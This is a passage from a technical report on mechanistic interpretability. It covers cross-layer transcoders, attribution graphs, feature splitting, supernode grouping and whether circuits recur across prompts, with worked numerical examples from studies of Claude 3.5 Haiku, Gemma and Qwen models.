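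Splitting may also help explain a result in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which reports that removing one feature at a time from CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had no effect for most features. On average, only about 185 features in the Gemma CLT and 255 in the Llama CLT had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy. When several features share a function, the others may compensate for the one removed. An unchanged output therefore does not show that the removed feature did nothing. However, a test on one feature will often fail to confirm that it has its own task, which is one reason researchers usually test groups.

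### Whether one decomposition has to be correct

So far, this report has treated splitting as a fault, assuming that some dictionary would have features of the right breadth. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects this assumption, which it calls the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the correct one. Mechanistic explanations at different levels can be equally real: in an explanation of a brain circuit, a neuron's firing is a single activity, while an explanation of the neuron covers how ion channels produce that firing by opening and closing.

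Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. A narrow feature may be the most informative part for explaining why Haiku wrote "during" in one sentence, but someone who wants to stop it from writing the word at all needs the whole family of features. On this view, a finer dictionary doesn't refute a claim of localization made with a coarser one, just as ion channels don't refute claims about neurons.

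How we divide a network into parts can change which kind of explanation applies. The small memory network is distributed if we take single weights as its parts. But its table of weights is also a sum of simpler tables, one for each stored pair. Each simpler table has a task, unlike a single weight, so the network is localized if we take these tables as its parts.

A model can have several good decompositions, but not every accurate decomposition is good. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for every text in the training data, each chosen to give the right output. It would reproduce the model's behaviour on those texts perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. It also fails the criteria of Williams and colleagues, since it can't be used to predict anything about a new text.

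Random variation between training runs is a harder case for pluralists than splitting. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. Of the roughly one million features in each, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and these accounted for 14% of feature activity. About half of the matched features were neuron features. The two dictionaries have the same size and training, so they don't differ in level, as cells and molecules do, but they mostly divide the layer into different parts.

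Both could still be useful, but that would not make their individual features parts of the model. If a feature exists only because training began from certain random numbers, it is hard to defend the claim that this feature performs a task in the model, even when a claim about the whole group of features around it would be true. It is uncertain how far this problem extends to Anthropic's CLTs. The experiment used per-layer transcoders that allow a fixed number of active features, whereas Anthropic uses JumpReLU. In JumpReLU transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski saw a substantial number of recurring features that did not match neurons, but they did not investigate what these were.

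### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has a second ambiguity, because researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues separate the two with a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is the internal item that carries information and has causal effects, and the content is what it represents. In a CLT, the vehicle is the unit with its encoder and decoders, and the label describes its supposed content.

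A claim of localization needs both a vehicle and a content, because it assigns a particular task to a particular vehicle, and for most features that task, such as detecting a city or promoting a word, is defined by content. The evidence can be good for one and poor for the other. In the "during" example, the content is clear enough, but many vehicles share it. In a graph for a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. This feature is a definite vehicle, but its content is a mixture.

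Arithmetic gives the clearest example of a feature being assigned the wrong content, because researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given kind. From ordinary text examples, Ameisen and colleagues concluded that one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they tested it on all additions of numbers below 100, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The feature was a real unit, but they had assigned it a task one step too late in the calculation. Suppressing it while the model works out 36 + 59 would not have exposed the mistake, because the model should lose track of the final 5 under either label. Testing it on 37 + 58 would distinguish the labels, because that sum also ends in 5 but neither number being added ends in 6 or 9.

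## How an attribution graph connects features on one prompt

A feature explains little until we know what makes it active and what it affects. An attribution graph records these connections for one prompt. Researchers draw it from a local replacement model, which they build for each prompt to match the underlying model more closely than the original replacement model does. Even the best replacement model for the 18-layer model agreed with the underlying model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. When the two disagree, a graph of the replacement model would explain an output that the underlying model never gave.

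### The local replacement model

The researchers first run the underlying model normally on the prompt and save every head's attention pattern, every normalization denominator, and every MLP output. They then make three changes to the replacement model.

The method fixes the attention patterns at their saved values. A head normally computes its pattern from the vectors in the residual stream, so changing one vector can make the head attend to a different position. With the pattern fixed, the head's output is a weighted average with constant weights, so doubling the vector at one position doubles its contribution. As a result, the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did.

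They hold normalization fixed in the same way. Normalization divides a vector by a number that depends on the size of all its entries, so anything that enlarges the vector also weakens everything already in it. Using the saved divisor turns this step into multiplication by a constant.

Finally, they add the errors back. At each layer and position, they subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the saved MLP output and keep the difference ε as a constant vector:

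y(ℓ) = ŷ(ℓ) + ε(ℓ)

Every activation and logit in the local replacement model now equals the underlying model's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of how open models prepare for later words, notes that this match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it further away. Even on the given prompt, the exact match isn't evidence that the features are the right parts, because the errors make up any difference. A transcoder with random features would also match exactly, but its errors would be very large.

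The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The whole model has become one large network whose units are features at particular positions.

### Nodes and edges

A graph of this network has four types of node. Token nodes are the vectors the model starts with at each position. Feature nodes are active features, with a separate node for each position where the feature is active. Error nodes are the constant vectors that the researchers added back. Output nodes are the logits of likely next tokens. By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open library that draws these graphs, includes enough tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten, according to its PyPI page. Token and error nodes have no incoming edges, and output nodes have no outgoing ones.

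The edge from a source s to a target t is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

edge(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

The virtual weight is the amount that the source would add to the target's input if its activation were 1. For a feature that reads at layer ℓₛ and a target that reads at layer ℓₜ, it is

w(s→t) = Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→ℓₜ) eₜ, summed over the layers ℓ from ℓₛ to ℓₜ − 1

Here dₛ(ℓ) is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the direction that the target reads. The matrix J maps a vector written at the source's position to what arrives at the target's position and layer, summed over every route. At each step along a route, the vector either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions the head connects.

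The "digital" feature from the previous section reads at layer 5 and has an activation of 3.2. If the target reads at layer 8 in the same position, only the vectors that "digital" writes at layers 5, 6 and 7 count, because the others are added after the target reads. If their dot products with the target's direction are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, and we ignore attention and normalization, the virtual weight is their sum, 0.30. The edge combines all three writes into one arrow with a value of 3.2 × 0.30 = 0.96. If the target were at a later position, "digital" could reach it only through attention heads, and a head with an attention weight of 0.5 would pass on half as much as the same head with a weight of 1.

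These edges have a useful property. The vector that the target reads is the sum of everything written before it: the token's own vector, the contributions of earlier features, and the errors. Each has arrived through fixed linear steps. The dot product of a sum with the target's direction is the sum of the separate dot products, and each of those is an edge. So the target's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

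zₜ = Σₛ edge(s→t)

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, which traces a model that takes images as well as text, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. It is complete for the pre-activation on this prompt, with attention held fixed and the errors taken as given.

In a simple example, feature T has a threshold of 1.0 and receives +0.4 from a token. Feature P has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. Feature Q has an activation of 0.5 and a virtual weight of −0.4, so it contributes −0.2. The sum is 1.4, which exceeds the threshold, so T activates at 1.4.

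The edges account exactly for the 1.4, but they don't directly give the effect of removing a source. Without P, the sum is 0.2 and T is inactive. Without the token, the sum is 1.0, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so removing either source makes T inactive, although P contributes three times as much as the token. Decomposition assumes that a researcher can add up the effects of the parts. In an attribution graph, this holds for the sum before the threshold is applied, but each source's effect on T's activation depends on the other sources.

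Ameisen and colleagues' main example of a real graph is for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three main paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word lead to features that promote its first letter in the right position in the acronym, and these lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Some influence also goes directly from the words to the output. This looks like complex localization, because different parts handle different letters and pass their results forward.

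### Influence and pruning

That description covers only a small fraction of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers need a way to rank nodes by importance. A feature's direct edge to the output is a poor measure of its importance because the feature may act mainly through other features.

For the ranking, the researchers first convert each node's incoming edges to shares by dividing each edge's absolute value by the sum of those absolute values. T's inputs have absolute values of 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8, so the shares are 0.22 for the token, 0.67 for P and 0.11 for Q. Q gets a positive share even though its edge to T is negative. The researchers could instead set negative edges to zero, which would give shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.

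Write A for the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of A² adds up the two-step paths between a pair of nodes, with the shares along each path multiplied together. A³ does the same for three-step paths. The influence matrix adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. *SCAN* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to edit what a model knows, derives this formula by assuming that A is small enough for the series to converge. A graph without loops doesn't need this assumption, because its paths can't repeat and the sum has finitely many nonzero terms. Every edge in an attribution graph leads to a later layer, so no path can have many more steps than the model has layers, and all higher powers of A are zero. Multiplying I − A by I + A + … + Aⁿ therefore gives exactly I once n is large enough,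 so the sum is the inverse of I − A.

Suppose T supplies half of the input to the output "DAG", P supplies 30% directly, and an error node supplies the other 20%. T's influence on the output is 0.50. P's influence is 0.30 directly plus 0.67 × 0.50 through T, or about 0.63, so P ranks above T despite its smaller direct share. This score is useful for ranking, but it doesn't measure causal effect. It uses absolute values, so two paths that cancel each other out both raise it.

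Pruning removes nodes first and then edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the outputs, weighting each output by its probability, and keep the top nodes until they account for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges until they account for 98% of the total. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths in a graph that a person can still read.

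For another prompt that calls for an acronym, they published the results at four node thresholds. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, where everything removed counts as error.

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to completeness, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. A few dozen nodes account for a good part of the influence, which favours localization. But influence tails off gradually, and no point in this table clearly separates the mechanism from the background. The number of parts in a published graph is therefore partly the researcher's choice. It also depends on how the transcoder was trained. Contributors to Neuronpedia recommend training a transcoder with five to ten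 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

### One-way influence and generated text

One of the four tests for complex localization is whether influence goes only one way. The transformer's design ensures this within a single run, so no path in the graph can return to the node where it began. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines its circuits as "weighted acyclic digraphs", which are networks of one-way arrows without loops.

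A graph would therefore have no loops even if none of its features had a task of its own, so the absence of loops is not a finding about the model. The evidence for complex localization has to come from the other tests.

Each token the model generates becomes input to the next run, so a feature in one of the last layers can then affect features in the first layers. If this counts as feedback, a model that writes a paragraph might be an integrated system even though no single run contains a loop.

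Over a whole paragraph, a language model and the program that picks the tokens form a feedback loop. The model applies the same features at every position, so the features active on one token can change what those features do on the next. Each new token enters at a new position and leaves the vectors at earlier positions unchanged, but feedback doesn't require changing the past. In Watt's governor, the speed of the flywheel at one moment affects the valve, which affects the speed a moment later. We call this feedback because the same flywheel speeds up or slows down as a result of its earlier speed.

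The loop is narrow, though, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while each vector inside the model has thousands of numbers. The loop also runs through the entire model, so it doesn't show that any particular part regulates another.

An experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives some idea of how much the loop matters when a model writes a rhyming couplet. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features for the rhyme sound are active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features make attention heads attend to that position and bring the rhyme information forward. The experimenters suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without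 this intervention, the models produced the original rhyme at most about 60% of the time.

The experimenters then tested whether their interference had changed the rhyme by changing the words before it. They gave the models the altered second line without its last word and stopped interfering. The models went back to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. Most of the influence had evidently gone straight from the first line to the rhyme through attention, rather than through the words in between. Those words may have had some effect, since the original second lines led to the original rhyme almost every time. But that rate is inflated, because the experiment included only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully.

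In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word was active before the model wrote it. Strengthening such features on other texts often made the models write the word. In a few cases, the models also adapted the words before it to form a fitting phrase, such as "in the night". In the graph, the feature for "night" comes before all the words it affects, so the influence runs forward even though "night" is written last.

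An attribution graph covers one output. It represents tokens the model generated earlier the same way as tokens a user typed, so it does not show the loop in which the model's output becomes its later input.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

Two concepts can regulate each other without forming a loop in the graph, because a model can represent the same concept in several layers. Suppose a Copenhagen feature in layer 3 raises a Denmark feature in layer 5, which raises another Copenhagen feature in layer 7. Copenhagen and Denmark then strengthen each other, even though every arrow points to a later layer.

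Ameisen and colleagues found a case like this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". They compared graphs from a CLT and from per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features in total. The per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features. It also contained a group of Copenhagen features that activated a Denmark feature, which led Copenhagen and Denmark features to reinforce each other from layer to layer. In the CLT graph, the long path collapsed into features at layer 1, and the reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features did not appear.

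Average path length measures this collapse by counting the steps from the tokens to the output, with each path weighted by its strength in the influence calculation. For a capital-city analogy prompt, the average was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

Shorter paths are one of the main reasons to use CLTs. If seven Copenhagen features only amplify one signal, merging them loses little. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats such copies as redundant. Ameisen and colleagues add that long chains are fragile, because the researcher can't trace a path back past a layer whose transcoder lacks the right feature.

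The exchange with Denmark is different because merging can remove an interaction. Let c be the strength of Copenhagen in the residual stream and d the strength of Denmark, and suppose that each of three layers adds half of c to d and half of d to c. Starting from c = 1 and d = 0, the layers produce

(1, 0.5), then (1.25, 1), then (1.75, 1.625)

A single cross-layer feature can read c before the first layer and write exactly these additions at the three layers. Its reconstruction is perfect, but the graph has only one Copenhagen feature and doesn't show that Denmark affected it. The difference appears only under intervention. If an experimenter erases d after the first layer, the real layers end with c = 1.25, while the cross-layer feature still predicts 1.75.

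Whether an exchange of this kind makes a model an integrated system depends on how we count its parts. The Copenhagen features in different layers have different weights, so we could treat them as separate parts of a long chain, which would be complex localization. We could also treat them as one part spread over several layers, in which case the Denmark features influence a part that also feeds them. A CLT treats the Copenhagen features as one part when it merges them. But a CLT feature reads at only one layer, so the graph has no arrow for the Denmark features' influence on the merged feature.

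A CLT graph is weak evidence against integration. It would show a short forward path if the model had no mutual regulation, but it could show the same path if the model did. An analyst who relied on CLT graphs alone would probably mistake integrated processing for complex localization.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. A LessWrong post on the research behind *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that a CLT for GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' direct contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, while the contribution from per-layer transcoder features built up evenly over the whole model.

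Other CLTs crowd fewer of their features into the first layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B that could distribute 360 active features freely across the layers. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest. The last layer received only 0.9 because, Zhuo and colleagues explain, features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the outputs of the last ones. So even when a CLT doesn't crowd its features into the first layer, computation in the final layers is the most likely to appear under features that read from much earlier layers.

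The LessWrong post also describes a case where the collapse seems to remove a real intermediate step. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for forms of "sell" combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph has no matching verb-list features and suggests plain memorization. But the verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". The post says the model's true mechanism here is unknown, and that the per-layer transcoders might have introduced structure that the model doesn't have.

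The same caution applies to Copenhagen and Denmark. Ameisen and colleagues leave open how far the exchange they saw in the per-layer graph also occurs in the underlying model. The LessWrong post proposes a suitable test, blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if several layers independently contribute the same signal, but break down if a later layer depends on an intermediate result. For this prompt, an experimenter would erase the Denmark signal partway through the underlying model and check whether the Copenhagen signal weakens in later layers.

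## Groups of features and whether they keep their role across prompts

Whether Copenhagen and Denmark regulate each other depends partly on whether we count the Copenhagen features in different layers as one part or several. The same question comes up in nearly every attribution graph, because many features seem to do similar jobs. Researchers usually merge similar features into a group called a supernode, which they draw as one box and treat as one part.

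### Who draws the boundary of a part

In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt, and all three increase the activation of the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them. Because they found many such cases, they describe single features as often being "partial contributors" to a component of the model's mechanism.

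They have no fixed rule for choosing groups and call the process somewhat subjective. They merge features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They also tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors or graph edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

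On this account, the localized part is usually the group. Bechtel and Richardson's definition allows this, since a part's pieces can be scattered through a system. But while the features come from training, a researcher chooses the groups, usually with one prompt in mind. A researcher who groups the "Digital" features in an acronym prompt because they relate to the same letter might group them with features for computers in a prompt about electronics.

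The boundary of a group also affects the arrows in the simplified diagram. Ameisen and colleagues compute the arrow from group S to group T as a weighted average over the features t in T:

strength(S→T) = Σₜ eₜ · Aₜ(S) / Σₜ eₜ

Here Aₜ(S) is the share of t's input that comes from S, and eₜ is the share that comes from outside T. Suppose T₁ gets 60% of its input from the "Digital" group and the rest from other groups, while T₂ gets 20% from "Digital" and 80% from T₁. If they are drawn separately, they have arrows of 0.60 and 0.20 from "Digital", and a strong arrow runs from T₁ to T₂. If they are grouped, they have a single arrow of (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.2, or about 0.53, and the arrow between them disappears. Grouping does little harm if the two features act as one part, but it hides a step if they perform successive steps.

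Ameisen and colleagues prefer groups whose members raise one another's activation, which fits Simon's picture of a part with strong interactions inside it and weaker ones outside. They did not measure how coherent their groups are and left readers to judge whether the groups make sense. In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of perturbing the features. They therefore could not redraw a group to fit the result, but a different grouping might still have passed the same test.

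### Letters and digits

Two of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs are the strongest evidence for complex localization. In the acronym graph, a path runs from each word through its first letter to the answer, "DAG". The paths for "Digital" and "Analytics" first meet in a group of features that promotes "DA". Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to the N already in the prompt, also promote the answer. The groups vary in size, with six features promoting D as the first letter and only one promoting A as the second. Each group has a different task from its neighbours, and suppressing the features for a word also weakens the group for its letter.

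The second graph is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with "95". In arithmetic, researchers can describe a feature completely. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted the results on a square grid. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the sum, and a regular lattice of points means it depends on the final digits.

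In the graph, separate paths compute the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for that combination, which feeds into features for sums ending in 5. Two other paths use approximate magnitudes, one at lower precision and one at higher, and feed into a feature for sums near 92. The paths combine to give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

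Ameisen and colleagues describe the model as using several heuristics in parallel, and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. Schools teach a different method, which adds the units, carries a one and then adds the tens, and a researcher who had started from it would have looked for parts that don't appear in the graph. The smaller 18-layer model has similar families of features, but they are less precise, and it gets 98.6% of these sums right, while Haiku gets all of them right.

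The feature for 6 + 9 is called a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a table of sums. Such features are needed because a single threshold cannot pick out exactly the pairs with a given total, which Ameisen and colleagues call the parallelogram constraint. For example, a feature that is active on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 must also be active on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6.

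The same argument applies to any two of the ten ordered digit pairs whose sum ends in 5. So a feature of this kind that never responds to a wrong pair can cover only one of the ten pairs, and it takes ten such features to supply an exact "ends in 5" feature.

The model's own neurons also apply a threshold to a sum of inputs, so the constraint holds for them too. This is a reason to believe Haiku itself has an intermediate step between reading the digits and representing the final digit of the sum. It is a weaker reason to believe the step has one part for each pair of digits, because the model could use neurons that each respond to several pairs, some of them wrong, with the errors canceling out.

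### Weights that hold on every prompt

These examples show only what the parts did on one acronym and one sum. To pass the test of keeping the same task across contexts, a part has to do the same thing on other prompts. An attribution graph cannot show this, because much of what goes into it is specific to one prompt: the set of active features, their activations, the attention patterns and the errors. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should ultimately find interpretable units whose connections hold everywhere, and that their graphs are valid only locally.

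Part of each connection does stay the same. A feature can influence another directly through the residual stream at one position, through attention heads, or by way of other features. The route through the residual stream depends only on the transcoder's learned vectors, apart from the rescaling by normalization. Its strength is

V(s→t) = (Σ dₛ(ℓ)) · eₜ, summed over the layers ℓ from ℓₛ to ℓₜ − 1

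This is the virtual weight described earlier, with attention left out. For the "digital" feature and its target in layer 8, it is 0.30 on every prompt.

A researcher could in principle compute V for every pair of features to get a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model. The obstacle is interference. Millions of features share vectors of a few thousand numbers, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and nearly every pair has some weight between them. Many of these weights have no effect because the two features are never active together.

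In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. A few of the connected features made sense, such as one for ultimate frisbee, but many had no clear relation to games. They then checked the weights of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Some of those pairs might be active together in text outside the sample, so this suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

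Their correction multiplies each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

E is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation there. Three invented connections illustrate the effect of this weighting.

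| Virtual weight | Average source activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |

The correction removes the first connection, which is pure interference. For the game feature, it left many more connections that made sense. But it also ranks the third connection above the second, even though the third has a tiny weight, because the two features it links often occur together. Ameisen and colleagues found many real cases like this. *Circuit Insights* (2025), a study of how to interpret features from their weights, adds that the values depend on the texts used to compute the statistics.

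TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If a source feature's negative weight is so strong that it and its target are never active together, the average product of their activations is zero, so TWERA is zero too, as it would be for a connection with no effect.

For addition, the raw weights can be interpreted without correction. Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Their interactive display for the 18-layer model covers 2,931 features. Most connections made sense. Features for the separate numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum. For example, a feature for answers ending in 5 gets input from lookup-table features such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

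The restriction removes most of the features unrelated to addition, and with them much of the interference. It also leaves features that researchers can describe exactly from their grids, so they can check whether a connection makes sense. Because the weights match the tasks that researchers had worked out separately from the grids, the lookup-table features pass the test better than any others in these graphs, at least for sums written in one format. The constancy of the weights is not evidence by itself, since a trained transcoder's weights are the same on every prompt whatever they represent.

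Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found the weights mostly hard to understand, because of interference and because the weights omit everything that attention moves between positions. Exceptions include Haiku's features for harmful requests, which receive input from features for particular kinds of harm. For image models, however, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that researchers can read circuits of concepts directly from a cross-layer transcoder's weights, without computing attributions over a whole dataset.

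### Letting a program choose the groups

Labelling and grouping the features in one graph by hand can take a researcher an hour or two. Automating the work saves time and forces researchers to state what makes features belong together. Three methods from 2026 use different criteria.

The simplest way to group features is by what they seem to be about. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes, then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph. They compared these groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated, by giving a language model each group's description and asking it to pick out the texts that activate the group's features. It was right 81.8% of the time for the human groups, between 81.7% and 84.2% for the automatic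 ones, and 54.7% for random groups, where chance is 50%.

However, a group of features that is easy to describe may not work as a unit. The method ignores where the features are and how they influence each other. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by what they do. They measure how much each word of the prompt contributes to a feature's activation, and how much the feature contributes to each likely answer. They compare two features on both measures and take the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is low if either one is low. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. The method then averages these scores over the prompts where both features appear and uses the averages to cluster the features. This comes closer to grouping features by shared task, but the researcher still chooses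 the number of clusters by hand. Arora and colleagues note that earlier work offered no standard for what makes a good supernode, so they had to propose their own.

Arora and colleagues' results also suggest that the groups are not sharply separated. They used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when features are much more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group. On prompts about state capitals, their preferred method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. No variant they tested scored above 0.27. They applied the method to neurons, so transcoder features might separate more cleanly.

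*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tests each feature on new prompts before grouping it. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five short probes about the concepts involved, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B was active only on "is" in the original prompt. On the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", always before the word "capital", so the method named it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles and a name, and features with the same role and name form a group.

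For the Dallas prompt, the automatic method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while a person had sorted 21 features into five. The automatic grouping had a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the manual one. Completeness rises with the number of features included, so the higher score doesn't show that the automatic method draws better boundaries between groups.

To compare the groups by their effects, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state and strengthened those for Texas. They counted a success if at least one combination of groups made the model answer "Austin". They succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human groups. They had no successes when they shuffled the labels on the human groups, so the labels matter. But an average attempt strengthened 96.5 features with the automatic groups and 4 with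 the human ones. Since both groupings did about equally well despite this difference, passing the test does not show where a group's boundaries lie.

They then repeated the experiment for all pairs of states and for three other domains: fictional characters and their authors, products and their founders, and paintings and their painters.

| Domain | Swaps that worked, grouped features | Swaps that worked, random features |
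|---|---|---|
| States | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The success rates for grouped features are generous because they are based on the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair, with a search for the right strength. With all the groups together at one default strength, the method succeeded on 31.4% of the pairs of states and 6.7% of the pairs of books. The rate for states is still far above that for random features, but using the groups without tuning the combination and strength fails for most pairs.

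### The same feature in two graphs

Birardi and Paulo also examined features that appear in the graphs for two different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland. They sorted these shared features by whether they stayed in the same group, moved to the corresponding group for the new entity, or were in unrelated groups.

| Domain | Same group | Corresponding group | Unrelated group |
|---|---|---|---|
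| States | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Paintings | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| Products | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Books | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |

They suspect that the high figure for unrelated groups in books comes from trouble matching literary names. Otherwise, most shared features keep their group. But the table covers only features that appear in both graphs, and many don't. Features in later layers are less likely to be shared. For two states, shared features averaged 54% of the features in either graph in early layers and 29% in late layers.

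The most revealing features are those that move to a corresponding group. The same fifteen features were named "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. Birardi and Paulo count this as an appropriate change, since the answer changed. But neither name can describe what these features do. They might promote state capitals in general, or mark where an answer is due, while other features select the city. The method took the names from probes that mentioned Austin in one case and Sacramento in the other. Someone who saw only the Dallas graph would have localized "say Austin" in features that also take part in saying "Sacramento".

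### A graph for one prompt and a circuit for a task

The same arrangement of features might recur across prompts even if the features themselves change. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for Haiku, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin", although a more direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes. Their graph for Oakland has the same arrangement, with California and Sacramento in place of Texas and Austin. They call their case studies "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and they suspect, but don't guarantee, that it operates more widely.

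Patel and colleagues tested the recurrence on a larger scale in Gemma 2 2B. They wrote 100 questions of this form, half about US states and half about countries, and their method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the graphs. In two of the other three, the features were present but the method missed them. The language model that formed the groups was given each prompt, which may have helped it find the expected step. Still, the result suggests that the same pattern recurs across prompts with different features in the same place, such as the Texas features on one prompt and the California features on another.

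Other studies look for recurring attention heads, which attribution graphs do not break down into features. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give instructions with prompts that give examples, and found that on average 73% of the heads relevant to a task were the same for both. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied heads involved in contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour words already in its context. It found 80 heads by searching many kinds of relation together, and 75 of them also appeared in at least one search on a single kind.

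*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that circuits are "stable structures encoded in the model's weights" rather than constructed anew for each input. The weights are stable, but different inputs can use different parts of them or use the same parts differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each of a set of prompts in which the model must identify who received something, then clustered the circuits. They grouped first by sentence template and second by language, so even within one task the wording affected which signals the heads used.

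A part that recurs may also be too general to explain anything in particular. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both recurrence and generality on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they defined the circuit as the 10% of units with the most influence on the answer. They then measured what share of each circuit consisted of units that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples.

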